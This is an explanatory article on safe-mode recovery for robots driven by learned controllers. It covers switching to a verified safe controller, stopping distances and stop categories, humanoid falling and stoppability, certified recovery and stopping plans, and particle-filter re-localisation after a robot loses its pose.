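# Safe-mode recovery for learned robots: stopping, re-localising and replanning before the learned controller resumes

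## What safe-mode recovery is and how its parts fit together

Safe-mode recovery is a procedure for robots normally controlled by a machine-learned program. When the robot meets a situation the program cannot handle, or loses track of its position, the procedure brings it to a safe state, gathers more sensor data, makes a short, cautious plan, and returns control to the program only once specified conditions are met. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists applications of the core mechanism for switching control in road vehicles, walking machines, manipulator arms, aircraft and spacecraft.

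Safe-mode recovery relies mainly on four pieces of software. The learned controller is trained from data and normally chooses the robot's movements, but nobody has proved it safe. The safe controller is simpler, and engineers have checked it well enough to rely on it when they do not trust the learned one. A monitor watches the robot and raises an alarm when the learned controller should not continue. The switching rule runs at fixed intervals and determines which controller controls the robot until the next run. Authors also commonly call the learned controller "primary", "advanced" or "high-performance", and the safe one "backup", "baseline" or "high-assurance". Many combine the monitor and the switching rule into a single "decision module".

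Safe controllers are often simple. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the architecture to deep-learning systems, the safe controller typically halts the machine or carries out a manoeuvre from classical control theory. Designers have to give the switching rule more thought, because they must work it out anew for each system.

Even a perfect safe controller can't prevent harm if it takes over too late. The safe set is the set of states from which the controller can still keep the robot out of harm. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

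In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) define the safe set R as the largest set of states that contains no harmful state and that the safe controller never leaves. If a state s is in R, then so is f(s, β(s)), where β(s) is the action the safe controller would take in s, and f(s, a) is the state one time step after the robot takes action a in s. The switching rule therefore rejects any action a from the learned controller for which f(s, a) is outside R, and puts the safe controller in charge.

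A simple example is a ground rover whose safe controller does nothing but brake at the maximum deceleration, a. From speed v, the rover stops in a distance of v²/(2a), so its safe set consists of all states in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

### One recovery from start to finish

A hypothetical warehouse robot 0.8 m wide drives at 2 m/s down the middle of an aisle 2.4 m wide. Its switching rule runs every 0.1 s. Its total reaction delay, from an event in the aisle to the moment the brakes act, is 0.3 s, including sensing, computing and the wait for the next run of the rule. Its brakes slow it at 2 m/s².

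During the reaction delay the robot covers 0.6 m. Braking takes one more second and, by the rover formula, another 1.0 m. The robot therefore needs 1.6 m to stop, and a designer who used the braking formula alone would place the edge of the safe set 0.6 m too close to the obstacle. A robot that stops in the middle of the aisle leaves 0.8 m on either side, exactly its own width, so a second robot of the same model has no clearance to pass.

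Suppose the racks look alike for thirty metres, and the robot's running estimate of its pose (its position and orientation) slips by one bay. The laser scan no longer fits the map, so the monitor raises an alarm. The next time the switching rule runs, it switches control to the safe controller, which brakes the robot to a halt.

While stationary, the robot can sense more widely than it could on the move. It takes longer scans, turns its cameras, and searches for rack labels it did not need before. It uses these observations to re-localise, which means working out its pose afresh after the running estimate has become unreliable. With a new pose and a current picture of the aisle, the robot plans one short, slow movement, such as creeping forward to the next rack label to check that the label is where the map shows it.

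Re-entry, the return of control to the learned controller, is considered only after the robot has stopped, re-localised and replanned. The re-entry criteria are the conditions that must hold first. Designers may require them to hold continuously for a set hold time, so that a single lucky reading is not enough. They may also require the robot to be in a re-entry set, a smaller region inside the safe set where any controller, however bad, can act briefly without taking the robot out of the safe set. The recovery time runs from the alarm to re-entry, including any time spent waiting for a person.

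### Spacecraft and factories

Spacecraft operators have relied on safe modes for decades. When a spacecraft's computer detects a serious fault, it shuts down nonessential systems, usually the scientific instruments, and waits for the ground team to find out what went wrong. Under NASA's software engineering handbook, a spacecraft is in a safe state when its temperature and orientation are stable, it gains more power than it uses, it transmits a signal, and it can receive commands but needs none urgently. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, requires fault protection to put the spacecraft into such a mode without help from Earth.

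NASA's *Fault Protection* describes this "safing" as a general-purpose response. Its main attraction is that one response can cover many faults, including ones that no engineer foresaw. Engineers diagnose the fault afterwards. Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026) reported a recent case that followed the same order. In November 2026, the instruments on the orbiter Mars Odyssey were off while engineers tested a reaction wheel, one of the spinning wheels that turn the craft, after the wheel had stopped.

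A spacecraft that waits in safe mode loses observations and little else. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter stayed in safe mode from late August to early December 2009 and then resumed operations. But a robot blocking an aisle has at most a few minutes before other traffic needs the space.

The pairing of a trusted controller with an untrusted one has a separate origin in factory automation. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, present the Simplex architecture as a remedy for plants whose staff are afraid to change the software. They describe a process improvement that worked in a pilot plant but never reached the factory, because the technician who had written the control code was gone and the last attempt to modify it had brought the whole process down.

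Simplex lets the new, untrusted module run, but a trusted "safety unit" controls the module's communication with the rest of the system and can keep the system in a safe state. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. By their account, the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied Simplex to a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha restated the idea more generally in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, generalised it further, treating Simplex as a way to combine any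 two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

This early work did not focus much on returning control to the untrusted controller after a failure. According to Phan and colleagues, the safe controller in traditional Simplex "remains in control forever" once it has taken over, and they found relatively little research on switching back. Leaving the safe controller in charge is sensible after a botched software upgrade, because the old program keeps the plant running while programmers repair the new one. But a robot whose safe controller can only brake stays stopped until somebody comes.

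The 1995 design did have something like re-entry criteria. A new module first ran with its output monitored but unused, and took over only after that output had settled. Later designs place similar conditions on switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module switches back once the system is safe and stable. Phan and colleagues also retrain the learned controller while the safe one is in control, so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake that led to the switch. Proving that it is safe to switch back is a separate problem.

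Some systems still rely on a person to decide when the learned controller resumes. In the strict sense, latching means staying in the safe mode until a person resets the system. Hobbs and colleagues use "latched" more loosely, for any system that waits for a separate release condition, such as a person's approval, a fixed time or a particular configuration of the machine. Their "unlatched" systems hand control back as soon as the original violation ends.

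When a robot has several layers of control, the layers may have to switch to their safe controllers together. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues studied a rover with one component that picks destinations and another that steers. When the battery runs low, the destination planner's safe controller sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. The battery is certain to last only if the steering component switches to its own safe controller at the same time, since its normal controller may take a route that uses more energy.

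### What raises the alarm

An alarm can come from unfamiliar input, a lost pose, a predicted collision or a hardware fault. Engineers call input out of distribution when it is unlike the data used to train the controller. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe ordinary causes of such input, such as heavier fog than the designers planned for, a camera that has begun to blur, or a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. Thin training data can have the same effect, as with a legal traffic sign that rarely appears in the training images.

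The cause of the alarm largely determines what the recovery has to achieve. If a person steps out in front of the warehouse robot, the learned controller may be working well, and the problem ends once the person has moved on. A robot that has lost its pose can still brake, but it cannot drive to a parking bay because it does not know where the bay is. If a camera has failed, collecting more images from it will not help. Unfamiliar input is the most difficult case for re-entry. If a sheet of torn plastic film hangs across the aisle and looks like nothing in the training data, it is still unfamiliar after the robot stops, so handing control back with the film in view recreates the situation that set off the alarm.

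Some failures raise no alarm. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot that picks up the wrong cup may still pass every check on its sensors and timing. They also warn that one stale estimate of the robot's state can cause errors in both the planner and the safety check, so two components that share an input provide less protection than two independent ones.

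A more sensitive monitor misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms. How much the false alarms matter depends on the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with fighter aircraft. A lift door that reopens for nobody delays passengers by a few seconds, while one that fails to detect a person can injure them, so designers accept many false alarms. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up when it predicts a crash. In May 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Yet during development one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also decided that a pull-up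 did not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

False alarms are also a problem for the warehouse robot, which has no pilot but runs its switching rule 36,000 times an hour. If one run in 100,000 produced a false alarm, the robot would stop unnecessarily about every 2.8 hours. A fleet of fifty would make 18 such stops an hour, each one blocking an aisle. That would give supervisors the same incentive as pilots to loosen or bypass the monitor.

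False alarms are hard to count, though. Gao and colleagues note that an alarm is not false just because the intervention prevented the failure. A log with many stops and no collisions could come from an oversensitive monitor or a very good one, and telling them apart takes independent evidence of what would have happened without the stops.

### Safe, ready and moving again

Gao and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "recovered". Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard, task recovery restores the conditions for reaching the goal, and task resumption continues the work. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

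In the aisle, safe-state recovery is complete when the robot has stopped clear of everything. It may still be unable to tell which bay it is beside, so it cannot fetch its pallet. Once it has re-localised and found the way ahead clear, the conditions for its task are restored, provided the pallet is still there. If a forklift driver has taken the pallet, the robot is safe and localised but has no task to resume. Resumption begins when the robot sets off towards the pallet again.

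The distinction also helps avoid mistaking a software restart for a recovery. Reloading the saved plan restores the computer's state from before the stop, but people and goods have moved since. Gao and colleagues therefore want the robot to confirm its own state and its surroundings with fresh observations before it reuses an old plan. The stop itself can also make the old plan unsafe. Hard braking may shift a tall load, and the robot could then tip over on a route that was safe before.

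Standing still is not always safe. A wheeled robot on a level floor can usually just stop, and vehicle regulation builds on a similar idea with its minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip. But a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. Engineers suppressed the Cassini probe's safe mode during the engine burn that put it into orbit around Saturn, because a probe that shut down halfway through the burn would have flown past the planet.

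## Bringing the robot to a safe halt

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes under power, then cuts the power once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes under power but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, designers choose between those two by assessing the machine's risks.

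The categories fit robot arms well. In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to the *Glossary* of arm maker Universal Robots. An arm swinging a car door past a fixture could hit the fixture, and a gripper that needs power to hold on would drop the door. Universal Robots uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related parts of the control system develop a fault. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path. In the ABB arm controller described in *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about one second. A category 2 stop also keeps the arm on its path, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. The motors then keep holding the load, so the arm can restart quickly, but a control fault could still move it.

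A category 0 stop leaves a wheeled base coasting unless it has brakes that close when the power fails, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells people to stay out of a machine's working area while it runs down. A category 1 stop brings the base to rest in a controlled way, but the base then needs a parking brake if it is on a ramp. After a category 2 stop, the motors can hold it on the ramp for as long as the battery lasts. On a level floor, category 1 suits the warehouse robot. The categories cover only motor power, so the robot's sensors and computer can stay on for re-localisation.

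A robot that balances on legs will fall after a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop cuts power once the robot has stopped moving, so the robot will still fall unless it sits or kneels first. It stays standing only after a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose a robot moves at speed v, reacts after a delay t and then brakes with a constant deceleration b. During the delay it covers v·t. Braking takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). The stopping distance is therefore

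d = v·t + v²/(2b).

For the warehouse robot, this gives the 1.6 m from the earlier example, and each extra 0.1 s of delay adds 0.2 m.

Tyre grip limits the braking deceleration b to at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor and g is 9.81 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² therefore requires μ of at least 0.2. If a film of oil lowers μ to about 0.1, b falls to about 1 m/s² and the braking part of the stopping distance doubles.

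| Case | Speed (m/s) | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Delay doubled | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Oily floor | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Oily floor, delay doubled | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Oily floor, lower speed | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 |

If the robot reaches the oil with a safe set still calculated for a dry floor, it begins its stop 1.6 m from the obstacle and hits it at 1.4 m/s. The 1.6 m includes the distance travelled during the delay. The designer can prevent the collision by limiting the robot's speed. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives −b·t + √(b²t² + 2bd) as the highest speed from which the robot can stop within a distance d, which is 1.5 m/s for 1.6 m on the oil. The robot has to slow down before it reaches the oil, so it needs either an estimate of the grip ahead or a pessimistic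 assumption about it.

### When standing still is not safe

The formula gives the position where the robot will stop but does not show that stopping there is safe. A drone has no resting state in the air, so it must either hover, which drains the battery and requires a working pose estimate, or land, which requires clear ground below. A car that stops in a live lane obstructs the traffic behind it.

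A two-legged robot falls over without power because its controller must keep correcting its balance. Machine-safety standards, however, assume that a machine without power is harmless. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell around a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, which carried small cubes between two stations on a conveyor. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety-rated controller sent a stop command by radio and the robot came to a balanced stand with its motors on. By the IEC definitions this looks like a category 2 stop, which is not permitted as an emergency stop. Ding and colleagues say it resembles category 1, but leave the classification open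 until someone has verified whether and when the robot cuts its power.

The electronics took about 0.12 s to pass the command on, while the mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 s. The stopping time depends largely on where the robot is in its stride. With both feet on the floor it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it must first finish the step and plant the foot where it can halt its motion. Braking harder does not always help, because stopping too abruptly can knock the robot over.

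Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 s, which is consistent with the radio delay they measured, at most 39 ms. However, the radio link's watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop when messages cease, allows up to 192 ms, which would bring the total closer to 1.3 s.

These tenths of a second increase the floor space needed. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard behind it at S = K·T + C. K is the speed of an approaching person, 1.6 m/s for someone walking. T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it. The first term alone is 1.76 m at 1.1 s and about 2.1 m at 1.3 s. The workspace measures only 3 m by 1.5 m. If the robot is walking towards the curtain, the distance must be greater.

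Ding and colleagues tested the halt by breaking the radio connection or shutting down the safety controller in four different ways, three times each. The G1 robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 s every time, but twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. A conventional Siemens emergency stop cuts power through two monitored switches, with a calculated rate of about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for the G1's balancing software, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that the whole system is certifiable.

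### Predicting whether a humanoid can stop

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, try to find out in advance which states a humanoid can stop from. For a state x, they define V(x) as the probability that a given stopping controller brings the robot from x to its final standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, forbidden collision or overextended joint. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold α. The set of stoppable states is a probabilistic counterpart to the safe set, and it depends on the stopping controller.

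Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so the group trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then copied the recorded states into a simulator and triggered the stop from each one, sampling most densely where the network's errors were largest. With 7,339 simulated stops, the network recognised 87.9% of the states from which the robot could not stop safely. Uniform sampling needed 12,564 stops to reach 89.2%.

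Roughly 30% of the evenly sampled states were unstoppable, usually because the robot hit something rather than because it lost balance. In the typical failure, the legs stood still and the upper body struck an object while the arms moved into position. The stopping controller moves the robot into a fixed pose with both arms raised beside the body. It has no information about the surroundings, so a stop that works on an open floor can cause a collision next to a conveyor. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and low while it was only walking.

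In simulations with more floor friction than usual, the share of unstoppable states unexpectedly rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the monitor detected only 74.7% of them instead of 88.8%. When the robot's feet cannot slip at all, its forward motion tips it over its toes. Less friction than usual made little difference, so oil on the floor, which endangers the warehouse robot, is a smaller problem for this humanoid than a very grippy floor.

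On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unstoppable states but would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the stoppable ones. In simulation, a stricter setting caught 99.4% of the unstoppable states but misjudged 38% of the stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, an industrial grade for the reliability of safety functions. This is too generous, because the share of simulated states that a network classifies correctly is not the failure rate of a safety function in service. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that a data-driven monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

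Standards for these robots are still in preparation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance, and a committee was still reviewing the draft in June 2026. The German standards body DIN lists a European version begun in January 2026. An IEEE study group has called for stability measures, test methods and standards for how humanoids should respond to a fall, according to The Robot Report. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires a safety function for the normal stop as well as the emergency stop. But Ding and colleagues point out that the standard is based on the assumption that a robot is safe without power.

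### Learning to fall and get up

A legged robot that can no longer stay upright can still reduce the damage from falling. In *Guardians as You Fall*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 to tumble on purpose. They start from three stable postures: standing normally on four feet, standing on the hind legs, and standing upside down, with all four feet on the floor and the back facing the ground. A robot that topples backwards from its hind legs is unlikely to regain a normal stance in time, but it can land in the upside-down one.

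A planning network chooses among three controllers. The working controller performs the task, the transition controller takes over when the planner detects a fall, and the recovery controller turns the robot from upside down back to its normal posture. The transition controller sets new target angles for the joints 50 times a second, so it can adjust them only about ten times during a fall, which lasts about 0.2 s.

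The group trained the transition controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward rose as the robot neared a stable posture and fell for hard vertical impacts and jerky movements. The controller learned to turn downward motion into sideways motion, much as an animal rolls when it falls. If the robot reaches one posture with too much momentum, it rolls on into the other. A version trained without these rolls produced two sharp peaks in contact force, while the full version's contact force stayed fairly flat.

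Wang and colleagues compared their learned fall with a controller that kept trying to stand and with a "damping" mode, in which the motors only resist movement. Damping is the closer of the two to cutting the power. When a 10 kg ball hit the simulated robot, the average peak contact force was 769 newtons with the learned fall, 1,898 with the standing controller and 1,737 with damping. The force varied widely between falls, with a standard deviation of 971 newtons for the learned fall, more than its average.

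The headline reduction of 20% to 73% in peak acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) combines simulated and real falls. When the group released the real robot from four angles, the reductions were about 25% to 50%. They averaged the results of three falls per angle for their own method but made only one fall with each alternative, to limit damage to the robot. The motion sensor also reached its upper limit, so the alternatives' true peaks may have been higher than recorded.

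The robot gets up separately, and only when a user gives the command, but it must respond to the fall without waiting for a person. This leaves a gap in the safety case, because the transition controller that handles the fall is also a trained network that nobody has proved safe. It can limit the damage once no safe options remain, but it cannot replace the safe controller.

### Recovering without stopping

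Some robots are safer if they keep moving. A racing car at 20 m/s that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 56 m to stop and ends up stationary on the track. Returning to a slower racing line that its engineers trust may be safer.

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, give this idea a mathematical guarantee. Their safe controller follows a reference trajectory, a planned sequence of positions and speeds over time. They combine the robot's errors in position, speed and orientation into a single distance from the reference, and the certified tube contains every state within a distance r. Before the robot runs, engineers must verify that every state in the tube is safe, that the safe controller never commands more than the motors can deliver there, and that the controller is contracting, meaning that any two neighbouring trajectories under it approach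 each other at a rate of at least γ.

The theorem states that if the robot switches to the safe controller at time τ, anywhere inside the tube, its distance D from the reference satisfies

D(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) · D(τ)

at every later time t. To see why, picture the shortest path from the reference to the robot and let the safe controller carry every point on it forward in time. Each piece of the path shrinks at rate γ or faster, so the whole path does too, and the new distance cannot be longer than the path. At the edge of the tube the distance is already shrinking, so the robot cannot leave.

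The time a recovery needs follows directly. Setting d1 = d0 · e^(−γT) and solving for T gives

T = (1/γ) · ln(d0/d1).

With γ = 0.5 per second, reducing the error tenfold takes ln(10)/0.5 = 4.6 s. Each further tenfold reduction takes another 4.6 s, so requiring a very small error before re-entry lengthens the recovery.

If wind, bumps and modelling errors can push the robot away from the reference at a rate of at most w, the robot stays in the tube as long as w is no greater than γr. However, its guaranteed distance from the reference levels off at w/γ instead of shrinking to zero, and the time for that distance to fall from d0 to d1 becomes (1/γ) · ln((d0 − w/γ)/(d1 − w/γ)). With γ = 0.5 and w = 0.05, the guaranteed distance levels off at 0.1, and falling from 1 to 0.2 takes 4.4 s instead of 3.2 s.

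The normal controller runs without interference until the switch. The monitor predicts the robot's path, finds when the robot would first leave the tube, and schedules the switch before then. An optimisation then searches for the best moment to switch. A poor choice makes the handover rougher but not unsafe, because the robot is inside the tube at every candidate time.

Berrueta and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone flying 12 m past an obstacle of uncertain size. The normal controller assumed an obstacle radius of 0.30 m, although the obstacle actually measured between 0.66 and 0.80 m from its centre along each axis. The safe controller assumed the full 0.80 m. All 20 flights were safe and took 5.2 s on average. A rival method that blended the two controllers' commands was also safe in all 20 but took 6.7 s. The faster flights passed closer to the obstacle,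 with a minimum clearance of 0.15 m against 0.23 m. A standard safety filter collided every time, but the researchers had given it only the wrong radius of 0.30 m, so its failures are weak evidence about filters in general.

The certified rate in these flights was γ = 0.14 per second. At that rate, the error is guaranteed to fall tenfold only after 16.4 s, about three times the length of the 5.2 s flight. By the end of the flight, it is guaranteed only to halve. The drone may well have converged much faster, but a guarantee this slow is of limited use for planning a re-entry, and the robot would learn more by measuring its actual error.

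The second test used a full-size IndyNXT racing car at the Putnam Park Road Course in the rain, at speeds up to 20 m/s. The car's normal controller followed an aggressive racing line and its safe controller a conservative one. The car made eight recoveries in 30 minutes. In one, the monitor predicted a violation in 1.68 s and scheduled the switch to the safe controller in 0.75 s, leaving a margin of 0.93 s. The sum of the sideways error in metres and its rate of change in metres per second had a median of 0.38 just before the switches and 0.04 after the recoveries.

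The car never lost the conservative line after a switch, but the test included no comparison runs without the monitor, so nobody knows how many of the eight situations would have ended badly. The onboard computer used simplified versions of the formulas to keep up with the car. Although the theorem covers learned controllers, the normal controller was a conventional planner in both tests. So far, the system only switches away from the normal controller. Berrueta and colleagues leave for future work a certified condition for switching back.

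### Stopping in the right place

A robot that does stop may have to fit into a particular space, such as a parking bay off the aisle, but its stopping point always varies. If the warehouse robot's delay varies between 0.25 and 0.35 s and its braking between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s², a stop from 2 m/s will take between 1.41 and 1.81 m, a spread of 40 cm. From 0.2 m/s, the spread is only about 2 cm.

*Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a planner, GeoDiff, that accounts for this spread. It produces a sequence of movements and a certificate, which is a set of geometric checks that a separate verifier can repeat. The certificate covers the robot's whole body along the whole route, including the corners that swing out when a rectangular robot turns. It also covers braking from every point where the robot is allowed to brake early, and shows that every possible final stopping state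 lies inside the goal. One fixed plan must work for all the permitted disturbances. An early emergency stop counts as safe but not as reaching the goal.

If a plan fails only because the stopping region sticks out of the goal, GeoDiff tries to shift the last movement. The region has corner points v₁, v₂ and so on, measured from the centre of the goal, with a margin of uncertainty r around them. A shift of length δ in direction u works if every corner satisfies |vᵢ + δu| ≤ ε − r, where ε is the permitted position error. For a given final movement and speed, the shifts that work form a single interval, which the planner can calculate exactly. It then checks the whole plan again, since the shift may have moved the robot closer to a wall.

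Zheng and colleagues tested GeoDiff on floor plans of real buildings, with a simulated robot 0.90 m long and 0.62 m wide that had to pass through a door, turn and stop within 5 cm of its target. Given 15 s per task, GeoDiff certified 61 of 139 tasks. A version without the shifting step and the reuse of earlier calculations certified 44. With only 5 s per task, GeoDiff certified 20. An established route planner found a path in 119 of the tasks, but only 13 of its plans were certified after conversion to GeoDiff's format. The conversion may account for part of that loss. A task without a certificate may still be possible, since the planner may have run out of time, but a robot in the middle of a recovery would be left standing where it was in more than half of these tasks.

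The guarantee depends on six assumptions. The models of the robot's body, movements and starting states must include the real ones, and the verifier's calculations must be conservative. Errors that the planner treats as shared, such as a common shift of robot and map, must have one physical cause. Every movement and braking manoeuvre must end within a known time. The real tracking errors, delays and braking must stay within the stated limits, and the map must include all occupied space until the robot has stopped.

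In a further simulation, the group broke one of these assumptions by having the robot follow the route taken from the certified movements instead of executing the movements themselves. In 140 runs with disturbances on the floor plans, the robot collided twice, both times on the same task. The certificate applied only to executing the certified movements, so these collisions were not failures of the certificate.

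The certificate holds only if the robot starts within the set of poses that the planner assumed. A robot that has just lost track of its pose cannot reliably specify such a set, so the assumption about starting states is the hardest for it to meet.

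## Finding out where the robot is and what surrounds it

A planner needs a starting pose, so a robot that halted because it lost its pose has to estimate it again before planning. While driving, a robot usually estimates its pose by odometry, which means adding up its own movements, measured by counting wheel turns or comparing successive camera images. Each step adds a small error to the ones before. Planetary rovers drift by about 2% of the distance they drive, according to *ShadowNav* (2024), so the error reaches about 10 m after 500 m.

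A robot normally estimates both its pose and the uncertainty in that pose, which grows as it drives. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a 655.8 m drive during which the rover's position uncertainty rose from zero to 32.92 m, about 5% of the distance. The pose estimate can also suddenly become wrong if staff push a halted robot out of the way while its wheel sensors are off, or if the software that matches scans to the map picks the wrong rack.

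A confident wrong pose estimate is more dangerous than an uncertain one. Perseverance's operators mark "keep in" and "keep out" zones on an orbital map, and as the rover's position uncertainty grows, it shrinks the keep-in zones and enlarges the keep-out zones. *Censible* (Nash, Dwight et al., 2024) shows a drive that ended early because the enlarged keep-out zones had closed a narrow corridor. The rover lost some driving time. If its position estimate had been wrong by 30 m with a reported uncertainty near zero, the zones would have stayed as drawn and the rover could have driven into a hazard.

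A confident error is also harder to undo. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011) points out that re-localising after a failure is often harder than starting with no idea of the pose, because the search begins around a completely wrong position. Software that discards readings that contradict the current pose works well while the pose is right, but makes recovery harder once it is wrong, because the discarded readings are the evidence of the error.

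Roboticists call the extreme case the kidnapped robot problem. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a situation in which a robot that has been tracking its pose successfully is suddenly somewhere else, and neither its sensors nor its software registered the move. The textbook separates this problem, where the robot starts with false information about its pose, from pose tracking, where it starts from a known pose, and from global localisation, where it starts with little or no information.

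### How a particle filter finds the pose

The standard tool for all three problems is the particle filter, also known as Monte Carlo localisation. It keeps a large set of guesses, or particles, each of which is a complete pose with a position and a heading. Every time new sensor data arrives, the filter goes through four steps:

1. It shifts each guess by the movement that odometry reports, plus a small random error.
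2. It works out what the sensors would read at each guess according to the map, and gives the guess a weight for how well the real readings fit.
3. It draws a new set of guesses from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. It reports the average of the guesses, or the centre of the largest cluster, as the pose.

Suppose the warehouse robot is in an aisle that ends in a wall at 30 m. After its latest movement, its four guesses for its distance along the aisle are 11.0, 11.5, 12.0 and 13.0 m. The laser measures 18.4 m to the wall. Each guess's weight is exp(−e²/(2 × 0.5²)), where e is the difference between the expected and measured distances to the wall and 0.5 m is the sensor's standard deviation.

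| Guess (m) | Expected distance to wall (m) | Difference (m) | Weight | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 | 19.0 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 22% |
| 11.5 | 18.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 44% |
| 12.0 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 13.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 1% |

The weighted average is 11.57 m, close to the 11.6 m that the laser reading alone gives. In the next set of four guesses, the one at 11.5 m will probably appear about twice and the one at 13.0 m will probably be gone.

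This selection leaves the plain filter helpless after a kidnapping. As *Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with LIDAR using Path Planning* (2022) explains, all the guesses have gathered around one pose, so none is near the true one when the robot turns up elsewhere. The augmented filter adds random guesses when the sensor data starts to fit badly. It keeps two running averages of the mean weight, w_fast and w_slow, and updates each after every scan by the rule

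w ← w + α · (w_avg − w),

where w_avg is the mean weight for the latest scan and α is much larger for w_fast than for w_slow. In the new set, the filter replaces each guess by a random pose with probability

p = max(0, 1 − w_fast/w_slow).

Both averages start at the example's mean weight of 0.55, with α set to 0.2 for w_fast and 0.01 for w_slow. Staff then push the robot into another aisle, and the mean weight for the next scan is only 0.05. The fast average drops to 0.55 + 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.55) = 0.45, while the slow one drops only to 0.545. The probability p is 1 − 0.45/0.545, or 17%, so a filter with 1,000 guesses scatters about 170 of them over the whole map. A second scan with the same mean weight raises p to 31%. If later scans fit as well as they did before the push, p falls below 5% after eight of them.

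In *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a simulated drone with four range sensors was moved without warning to a different place in an office. The augmented filter began adding random guesses about the drone's pose when w_fast fell below w_slow, and it recovered far faster than the plain filter. Some designers never let the probability of adding guesses reach zero. The wheeled service robot described in *NightOwl* (2020) uses a small minimum probability so that its filter always tests a few poses elsewhere.

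The trigger has two weaknesses in a warehouse. If the pose slips by exactly one bay in a row of identical racks, the scans fit almost as well as before, so w_fast barely changes and the filter adds few or no random guesses. The slip becomes detectable only when something distinctive, such as the end of the row, appears in the wrong place. The second weakness is that when people surround a robot whose pose is correct, the scans can fit badly, and the filter may then replace good guesses with random ones.

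Random guessing is also slow on a large map. A 600 m² floor divided into 25 cm squares and 10° headings has about 346,000 possible poses. At 170 random guesses per scan, a guess would land in the right cell after about 2,000 scans on average. Real filters can do better, because a guess in a neighbouring cell may be close enough for the filter to keep.

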